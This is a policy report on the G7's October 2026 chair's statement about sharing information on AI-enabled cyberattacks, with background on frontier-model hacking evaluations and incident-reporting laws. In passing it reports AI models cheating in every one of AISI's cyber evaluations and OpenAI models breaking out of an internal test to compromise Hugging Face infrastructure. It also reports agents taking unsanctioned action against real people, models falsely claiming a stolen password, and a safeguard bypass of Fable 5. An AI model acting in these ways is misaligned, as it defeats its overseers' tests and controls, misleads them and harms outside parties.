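# The G7 plan for sharing information and reporting quickly on cyberattacks involving advanced AI (October 2026)

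## The G7 and its work on AI and cyberattacks before October 2026

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which the governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate their policies. The European Union also takes part. In 2026, with France as chair, the group turned to the security risks of the most capable AI models, which had become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss those risks, and France then issued a chair's statement (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). By then the G7 had adopted two joint texts that touch on AI and cyberattacks, a ministerial declaration in May and a leaders' statement in June, but neither set up a way for one government to tell the others about an attack.

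### What the G7 is and what its texts can do

The G7 has no formal powers. It serves mainly to coordinate its members' policies and exchange views, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. One member holds the presidency each calendar year and sets the agenda, hosts the meetings, chooses the guests and leads the drafting. France invited Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland to the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does much of the G7's background analysis, also attended.

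Most of the G7's work happens in tracks, each run by one kind of ministry and with its own expert groups. Finance ministers and central bank governors meet in one track, digital ministers in another, and foreign ministers in a third. This arrangement is poorly suited to a serious cyberattack. If an attacker used an AI model to break into a bank, the financial supervisor, the national cyber agency and the ministry that deals with AI companies might each have part of the information, and each would normally talk to its own counterparts abroad.

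G7 texts are not legally binding. States do not ratify them as they do treaties, no court can enforce them, and a member that ignores one risks some embarrassment at most. To make companies report attacks, each member has to use its existing laws or pass new ones.

A joint declaration still carries some weight because every member has accepted every sentence. For the same reason, its verbs matter. Ministers who "acknowledge" or "welcome" something have not promised to do anything, and "as appropriate" lets whoever does the work decide when and how much to do. A chair's statement is weaker evidence of agreement, since the presidency issues it as a summary of the meeting.

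### Frontier models and AI-enabled attacks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models or systems of its time, so a model can drop out of the category within months as more capable ones are released. An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, such as finding flaws or breaking in. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement. Leaving a model to work through a company's network clearly qualifies, but it would be a stretch to include a fraudulent email whose spelling was corrected by a chatbot.

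The same AI model can help both attackers and defenders. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the programmers never intended, such as reading another customer's records. A model that can read a large body of code and work out how it behaves can find vulnerabilities, and both sides want that same output. A defender reports the vulnerability to whoever maintains the program, the maintainer writes a correction, and users install it. An attacker keeps the vulnerability secret and uses it against everyone who has not yet installed a correction. The wording of a request often doesn't show which of these the user intends to do.

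In early April 2026, the US company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own code for security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, the company announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations. The flaws were in important software, and an attacker with a similar model could also have searched for them.

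### How capable the models had become

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which are self-contained security puzzles. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI noted that these puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires combining dozens of steps across many machines.

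AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the same model, which AISI tested later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview improved between versions without a new model release, which is a problem for any government that plans to assess a model only at launch and rely on the result.

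AISI also tracks the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

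These abilities also spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so the developer cannot withdraw access after someone misuses one. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern held, an open model matching Mythos Preview's April performance would have arrived between August and November 2026. That is a rough extrapolation, and a joint UK and US evaluation in the summer still placed the open model Kimi K3 behind the leading American systems. But it suggests that restricting a closed model can delay the spread of its abilities by months, probably less than a year.

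The success rates in these tests should be read with caution, because the networks are simulations and AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But models have since reached real systems. TechInformed reported that in July OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI also disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine evaluations. Nobody set out to attack anyone in either case, so a reporting scheme that starts with identifying the attacker would have trouble handling such incidents.

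### The US order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and above "all but the most skilled human security experts".

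Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind on an AI model.

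The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Almost all public information about the report comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which is what defenders do every day. The company later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall such a widely used model.

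There was no agreed scale for settling the disagreement about severity. Anthropic said so itself and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Fortune (2026).

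Access to the Mythos line has remained limited even though the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are gone. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to its international Glasswing partners. It then released version 5.1 only to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to the version history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A defender in Germany or Japan who wants the strongest model therefore still depends on an American company to grant access.

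As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government that it would quickly notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant bypasses or patterns of misuse, and that it would share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Washington may well pass such findings on to the other six G7 members, but the published commitments don't require anyone to do so.

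### The August letter

In late August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which 150 other technology firms also signed, according to TechInformed. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and that defenders had limited time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) placed the letter in the context of a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure that was already under way.

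The signatories asked governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing threat intelligence and to "coordinate incident response and recovery around the world". They also wanted public money for essential services that cannot afford their own defence, and faster expansion of the programmes that give trusted defenders access to capable models. They did not ask for a legal duty to report incidents. Some of the signatories sell the models and tools that the letter recommends, but AISI's results independently support its warning.

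### The ministers' declaration of 29 May

The first of the two G7 texts predates both the US order and the letter. The digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris and made secure AI the first of their four priorities. They recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that they "may be misused by malicious actors", including for malicious cyber activities. They also said it was essential for governments to understand advanced AI. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists this part under "AI safety", a term the ministers avoided in favour of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI".

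The main new commitment on risk was modest. The ministers wrote that they "will initiate discussions" during the French presidency, involving the OECD and members of an international network of bodies that evaluate advanced AI, with the aim of "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". Comparable assessments would help countries such as Canada and Italy work out whether they were equally worried about a new model, but Canada would still need another way to learn quickly that someone had used the model to attack an Italian hospital.

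The declaration contains nothing on reporting cyber incidents. When it mentions reporting on AI risk, it means the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme under which AI developers publish accounts of how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The framework grew out of a process that Japan started during its 2023 presidency. The ministers commended a revised version of it and welcomed the larger number of companies taking part. These accounts describe a company's general practices and can take months to prepare. An incident report covers a particular event, often has to go out before anyone knows the full facts, and may contain details that would help other attackers if they became public.

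The ministers acknowledged the G7 Cyber Working Group, a separate group that focuses mainly on cybersecurity. In 2026 it was looking at AI, telecoms, small businesses and post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). Its work had contributed to the ministers' own discussions on AI, but they gave the group no new task.

### What the leaders asked for at Evian

The leaders met at Evian, in eastern France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US order. They unanimously adopted nine statements on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, none of them devoted to AI. The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, and most of it addresses finance officials.

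In that paragraph the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector. The ministers and governors were to include financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies in these discussions, and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial system, "to, as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of recent frontier models. They encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups".

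The request to the cyber expert group comes closest, of everything the G7 had adopted by the summer, to a plan for sharing information about attacks, but it falls well short of one. The leaders did not specify what information the group should share, with whom or how fast, and they set no date. The request does not cover incident reporting either. The group is a financial body, so a hospital or a water company would fall outside its normal field. The finance track continued to work on the subject, and by mid-October its ministers were planning tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

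The paragraph also leaves out the dispute over access to American AI models. The leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but only in a passage about energy and other commodities. They discussed access to the models in their meetings, where the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme came up. As techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) described it, selected countries or companies outside the United States would get access to advanced American models and use them to build stronger defences. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for a working lunch on the last day.

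The scheme appears in none of the texts quoted here, and a month later Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, still described it only as a reported initiative. The "trusted partners" in the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June were the American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5, which is a separate matter. Bitter argues that the whole episode shows the other members' dependence on Washington: they want to cooperate with it on AI while needing it less. That seems right, and the dependence also complicates information sharing. The US government is best placed to know what frontier models can do and is the first to hear from Anthropic when someone misuses one, but it had just cut off its allies without warning.

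At the closing press conference, President Macron went further than the leaders had in writing. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, described a platform on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about the models' effects on cybersecurity. He presented this as agreed by the leaders, and announced that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. France holds the G7 presidency until the end of December, and the United States will take over any unfinished work on the platform when its presidency begins in 2027.

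## What the ministers discussed on 20 October 2026

The G7 digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October to follow up their May declaration and the June summit in Evian. They discussed AI security and the protection of young people in the digital space, and France issued a chair's statement only on AI security. The statement supports a common approach to sharing information about AI risks and incidents. But judging by the detailed account in 春夏冬, it contains no deadline for reporting an incident, no common reporting form and no procedure for responding jointly to an attack.

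That account is based on a provisional Japanese translation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which published the results of the meeting on 21 October. Phrases translated back from Japanese may differ slightly from the official wording, and small differences can matter in such a cautiously worded text.

### The chair and the participants

France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the meeting. 春夏冬 gives only the minister's title, but Anne Le Hénanff held the post. She signed a pact with the French software industry as minister on 10 September, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. Messéant (2026), in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, still described her as the minister on 14 October.

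All seven member countries, the European Union and the OECD took part. Japan sent its Minister of Internal Affairs and Communications, Hisayuki Fujii. In May it had sent a more junior politician, State Minister Noriko Horiuchi, according to the ministry.

Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined as guests, but only for the item on young people. 春夏冬 reports no official reason for this limit. One likely explanation is that the AI item dealt with coordination between the G7's own working groups and with information that could help attackers if it leaked. France wanted to start an international effort on young people, so it had reason to include more countries. The drawback of leaving the guests out of the AI item is that the G7 could miss early warnings. Hospitals and banks in Brazil or India run much of the same software as those in France or Canada, and an attack could appear there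 first.

The proposal on young people was also the more concrete of the two. France suggested an "international platform for scientific cooperation on young people's online risks", and governments are to discuss how to launch it. This platform is a separate idea from the one Macron announced at Evian. In May the G7 had endorsed seven principles in this field, including age checks, parental controls and building protections into a service from the start. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that Le Hénanff called the protection of minors online "an international priority" at the time.

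### How much the chair's statement can prove

In May the G7 (2026) adopted a declaration that begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", after what CP24 reported were months of negotiation. The October statement is France's summary of a meeting, and the other members did not jointly adopt its wording. It is still probably a fair guide to the ministers' shared views, because other governments may well have seen a draft and would soon have objected if France had misreported the meeting. Calling a point from October "agreed" therefore means only that France presented it as the shared view of the meeting.

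The table sorts the passages by how France worded them, following the translation that 春夏冬 describes.

| Subject | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | The meeting stressed "transformative opportunities" | Agreed, as a general view |
| Two groups of risk | The statement sets them out | Agreed, as a general view |
| Opportunities and risks are "inherently global" | The French presidency recognised this | The chair's own view |
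| Measures by companies before and after release | Ministers discussed measures that companies could take | Discussed |
| Sharing information on risks and incidents | Members need a coordinated and convergent approach | Agreed as a need, without a method |
| The G7 as a forum for like-minded countries | The meeting stressed its "unique role" | Agreed, as a general view |
| Existing bodies and voluntary work with developers | It would be useful to draw on them | Agreed in principle |
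| A high-level group and other ways to coordinate | Members "were able to consider" several options | Merely possible |

None of the agreed points commits a government to a particular action. The most specific idea in the text, the high-level group, has the weakest status.

### Two groups of risk

The statement begins with AI's potential to raise productivity, improve public services and advance science and medicine. It then divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The second covers misuse by malicious actors, particularly for malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

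A break-in by an AI model can belong to either group. If a criminal gang directs a model to enter a hospital's network, that is misuse. The OpenAI models that compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July had no such instructions, so that case looks like unintended behaviour. Defenders might see much the same thing in both cases, at least in the first hours. A government would often have to share early news of an attack before it knew which group it belonged to, and a scheme that covered only misuse would probably cause delays while officials worked that out.

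It helps that the statement covers both kinds of risk together. The passage on misuse has firmer support than its place in a chair's summary suggests, because the May declaration, which every G7 member adopted, had already recognised the danger of misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

In one sentence, France attributed to its own presidency the view that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and effects, so their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". The attribution may just be a drafting habit. It could also mean that another member did not want to endorse the point, although there is no direct evidence of that. The United States had good reason to be careful with such language because in June it had treated access to two American models as a matter for its own export controls.

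春夏冬 observes that the G7 was discussing how to manage advanced AI across borders. The ministers did not debate whether to stop developing it, although Japanese Communist Party lawmakers had asked their government to press other countries for a pause or ban on the most advanced AI.

### What companies could do before and after release

France reported that the ministers discussed a range of appropriate measures that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but it reported no conclusion. The statement explicitly includes the period before a model is put into use or on the market, and the period while it remains there.

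春夏冬's account does not list the measures, but they might resemble recent practice. Before release, a company can test whether its model can carry out an attack from start to finish, and it can let a small group of defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. After release, it can look for customers who are using the model to break into networks, cut off their access and repair the safeguards they got around.

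Incident reporting matters both before and after a model's release. Most misuse will happen once outsiders have access, and the company running the model may be the first to notice it. But serious incidents can also start inside a company. The OpenAI models reached Hugging Face from an internal test, so a reporting duty that began only at release could miss a similar case.

But the statement creates no such duty. It describes measures that providers *could* take and leaves open whether governments should require them. France noted that members' domestic approaches were converging, which seems more plausible for the measures themselves than for how they are enforced. The EU has a binding law on the most capable models, Japan has backed voluntary reporting, and the US government turned to export controls when it was worried about Fable 5. All three could ask a company similar questions about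 how it tests a model but respond very differently to a bad answer.

### Information on risks and incidents

The passage on information comes closest to a promise about cyberattacks. It says that G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information on the risks and incidents connected with frontier models. This goes beyond the ministers' May declaration and is broader than the leaders' request to financial experts at Evian.

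"Convergent" is weaker than "common". Germany and Japan could each keep their own definition of an incident and their own reporting rules as long as these became more alike over time, so the same attack might count as an incident in Germany but fall below the threshold in Japan. This is probably the most that seven governments and the EU could accept without changing their laws.

The words "understanding" and "identifying" matter as much as "sharing", because a company that discovers an intruder usually can't tell from the damage whether a person or an AI model did the work. The model's developer may be able to tell from its own records if the attacker used a service the developer runs. It has no such records if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Governments would therefore need information from developers as well as victims, or they would miss much of the most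 useful information.

Limiting the subject to frontier models creates another difficulty, because a model can stop being a frontier model within months and still be good enough to break into a poorly defended company. A strict reading of the passage would leave out an attack with last year's model, while a broader reading would include any serious attack in which a capable model played a large part. The broader reading is more useful, since the victim has the same problem whichever model the attacker used, but France did not settle which reading applies.

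The passage concerns exchange among G7 members, so the position of the United States is especially important. Anthropic has promised to notify Washington of misuse, and if Washington passed those notices on, the other members could warn their own hospitals and banks. The October text gives them a better argument for asking Washington to share, because the US took part in the meeting and France recorded the need for sharing as a common view. However, the text doesn't oblige Washington to answer and sets no deadline for an answer.

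### Existing bodies and voluntary help

The ministers favoured working through organisations that already exist. France's text describes it as useful to draw on the work of members' national bodies and of international organisations, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Its examples are:

- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public bodies that test advanced models
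- the standards organisations ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which developers describe how they manage risk.

These four are sensible places to work out what a dangerous capability is or how to test for it, but none is set up to respond to emergencies. A standard, for instance, usually takes years to write. The sentence's general mention of national bodies is more relevant to a warning that has to cross a border overnight, since those bodies could include the national cyber agencies that receive incident reports and help victims.

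Voluntary cooperation suits some of this work, because developers know their models best and are more likely to show a government an embarrassing test result if it will not immediately lead to a penalty. It is less reliable for incident reports. A company whose model has just helped someone break into a power station has commercial and legal reasons to stay quiet, and those reasons become stronger as the damage grows. The statement leaves each member free to require companies to report incidents under its own law, but does not recommend doing so.

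春夏冬 argues that using existing bodies also suits Japan, which can contribute a framework it already runs. A new international organisation would have led to a contest over its design and leadership.

### The options for coordination

France worded its account most carefully on coordination, saying that members "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen it by building on existing G7 channels. These channels are four groups covering digital issues, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy. One option was a dedicated high-level group to help them work together.

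The same passage is the closest the statement comes to mentioning emergencies. The group would help the tracks coordinate in general, "including" when serious and fast-moving developments connected with frontier models affected several fields at once. An AI-enabled attack on banks and hospitals in three countries would certainly qualify. The sudden release of a model far better at hacking than any before it might also qualify, since a "development" need not be an attack.

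The reference to fast-moving developments describes how quickly events might unfold and doesn't commit governments to act at any particular speed. Coordination between G7 tracks is also not the same as a joint response. Senior officials could agree by phone that finance and digital ministries should share what they know, while each country still dealt with the attack by itself. Nothing in this passage supports describing the October meeting as an agreement on rapid reporting.

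### What Japan offered and what Canada wanted

Fujii told the meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models. He also wanted the Hiroshima process to respond nimbly to new risks and technical progress. That remark is about how quickly international rules adapt, which takes months or years, and has little to do with how quickly anyone reports an attack.

He then named three contributions Japan could make. The most relevant was cooperation on safety, including risk assessment and information sharing, with the other G7 countries, the OECD and others. Japan would also use the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, a voluntary group of supportive governments, to spread the G7's values worldwide. Finally, it would work with like-minded countries and countries of the Global South to create an "ecosystem" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

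The offer on information sharing closely matches the chair's text and also lacks detail. Fujii did not name a Japanese agency that would send or receive reports, at least in the ministry's account as 春夏冬 relays it. The Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU on its list in August, so it could in principle carry a warning far beyond the G7. But it currently exists to support a set of guidelines, and sharing details of an unrepaired flaw with so many members would be risky.

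On 22 September, Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation to deal with AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Four weeks later, France's statement instead emphasised existing bodies and channels. This shows that Solomon's idea had not become a common position by 20 October, but it doesn't show that the others had rejected it, since a high-level group could be a first step towards an organisation or a substitute for one.

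### Whether the result is a plan

The statement says that G7 members should share information with one another about risks and incidents connected with frontier models. This only partly settles who would tell whom and what they would pass on. A plan for sharing information about attacks would also set out how soon members share it and what the recipients do next, which the statement does not cover.

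Suppose an electricity company in Canada found on a Friday evening that an AI model had broken into its control network. Officials in Ottawa would know from the October text that their partners considered such information worth sharing, but not which office in Paris or Tokyo to call, whether to call that night or after the investigation, or which details to hold back to protect the company. Canada may already have good answers from older arrangements between cyber agencies, in which case the statement would add only a political reason to use them.

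"Plan" therefore somewhat overstates what the ministers produced. They recognised a need and looked at some ways of meeting it, which is a normal early stage of G7 work. The word would fit better if members later chose one of the options and set a task and a date for it.

Four days earlier, finance ministers and central bank governors had also discussed how frontier models affect cyber risks in the financial sector and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". They met in Bangkok, according to the French presidency's communiqué as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. The news agency took the communiqué as partial confirmation of a Financial Times report that tabletop exercises might follow. An exercise would at least require officials to establish whom to contact. But the communiqué, like the chair's statement, reports only a discussion, and it covers only the financial sector.

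Macron said ministers were to finalise a platform for frontier models in September, but 春夏冬's account of the October meeting does not mention it. The platform may have continued in another form, since the statement also refers to like-minded countries and shared approaches, but there is no sign that the ministers finalised it.

French and Japanese officials held a regular meeting on digital policy in Tokyo on 5 November, with AI security as one of four subjects. France explained the outcome of the G7 ministers' meeting and Japan described its progress with the Hiroshima process, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The two governments announced no new agreement or joint project, and the article, published in mid-November, still described the high-level group as an option.

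## Deciding which incidents to report, and how quickly

春夏冬's account of the October statement does not define "incident", so anyone building a G7 reporting scheme would first have to decide which events to include. The members could draw on many existing laws. Most apply to organisations that suffer cyberattacks, and a smaller, newer group applies to companies that develop AI models. An AI-enabled attack can fall under both groups of laws or neither.

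### Four kinds of event

In the most familiar kind of attack, a criminal gang or an intelligence service picks a target and has a model do much of the work. The victim may notice the intruder, and the company running the model may notice the requests behind the intrusion. The national cyber agency normally learns of neither until someone reports it, but it can then compare reports from several victims and recognise when the same attacker is responsible.

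A model can also act outside its instructions without anyone directing an attack. Whoever gave the model its task is best placed to notice, because they know what they told it to do. Governments have started to plan for this case separately. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that officials were working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had warned in September that incidents involving AI acting autonomously were increasing, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

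Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who has them can remove the model's safeguards and run it without the developer having any record of its use. Only the developer, or a cloud company that stores the weights, is likely to notice the theft, and it may be months before anyone else is harmed. A warning would be most useful before then, so a scheme that required reports only after damage had occurred would produce them too late.

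A developer, an outside researcher or a criminal may also discover a serious flaw before any attack. It could be a vulnerability in ordinary software, or a way around a model's safeguards like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. These discoveries are now very common. Narayan reported that two British pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments.

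No international scheme could handle an urgent report about each of these flaws, and most don't need one because the software's maintainer can fix them quietly. It would make more sense to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the few in very widely used software that will take a long time to fix.

### Why the victim often cannot tell

A victim can rarely tell from its records of connections, commands and altered files whether an AI model carried out an attack, because a person or a conventional program can issue the same commands. The speed of the attack is a clue, but attackers have used automated tools for decades.

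There are exceptions. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program that sent written requests to an open-weight model and ran the commands it got back. The requests were stored in the program, so investigators could read them. An attacker who keeps the model on a separate machine leaves no such evidence with the victim.

A developer may see what the attacker asked its model to do, but it can't see the victim's network. It may be unable to tell a break-in from a security test the target has paid for, especially if the user lies about it. It also can't rely on the model's account, since a model may report that it has stolen a working password when it hasn't. A cyber agency could resolve many of these doubts by comparing the developer's records with the victim's, if both sides report before either deletes its logs.

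Victims should therefore report a serious intrusion based on what it did, even without proof that an AI model took part. They should record AI involvement separately as confirmed, suspected or unknown. "Unknown" would probably be the usual answer in the first days. If a developer later found activity matching the intrusion, the agency could correct the entry without starting a new case.

Current forms only partly support this. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more detailed form that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced in November. The form covers whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and it uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Mascellino does not list a question about AI among the changes. The UK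 government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, but the details will come in later legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's terms are the closest thing to a shared international vocabulary. Its 2024 paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper also has separate terms for serious incidents and disasters.

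The terms "hazard" and "incident" help to classify events that have not yet caused harm. The theft of a model's weights would be a hazard until someone used them to do harm, as would the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. A criminal's successful attack on a hospital using a model would be an incident. Spying is harder to classify. An intruder who copies a company's files without disrupting its systems has done damage, but whether that counts as harm to property or a breach of legal rights may depend on what was in the files.

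In February 2025 the OECD followed this with a common reporting framework. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what kind of AI system was involved. Countries can keep their own laws and still collect comparable information. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting.

The framework would work well for a full report written weeks after an attack, when investigators know the answers, but it would be far too long for a report on the first night. The voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, to which 31 organisations had responded by 2 October according to 春夏冬, does not cover individual incidents.

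A cyber reporting scheme based on a definition of AI incidents would miss attacks where the victim can't show that AI was involved. It could also include events with only a distant connection to AI, because of the word "indirectly" in the definition. The G7 would do better to use the OECD's terms to classify events and take its reporting thresholds from cybersecurity law.

### The duties that already exist

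The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026. It includes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because that is the only law here triggered mainly by product flaws.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Time limit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to an essential or important organisation, or considerable damage to others | National incident response team or another competent authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month after that | Binding through each member state's own law |
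| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in a digital product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident | Reporting duty binding since 11 September 2026 |
| EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but linked to a binding duty in the AI Act |
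| California: SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| US: CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Not yet binding; final rule still at the White House on 10 November |
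| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | An incident with a significant impact on the continuity of an essential service, with a similar duty for some digital services | The sector's regulator | 72 hours | Binding |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Also incidents that could have a significant impact, or that compromise a system without interrupting it | The regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Not yet law; due back in the House of Lords on 7 December |
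| Japan: 2025 cyber response law | An intrusion into an important computer of a core infrastructure operator, or an event that could lead to one | The responsible minister and the prime minister | Set by ministerial order | Passed in May 2025, with the duty to begin within 18 months |
| Canada: Bill C-8 | An incident that interferes or may interfere with a vital system or service | The Communications Security Establishment, the national cyber agency's parent body | Set by regulation, at most 72 hours | Introduced in June 2025; the duty also needs regulations before it can start |

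France, Germany and Italy come under the EU rules. NIS2 applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. An organisation's early warning has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, a separate Commission regulation sets more precise criteria for which incidents to report. These include a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft of trade secrets.

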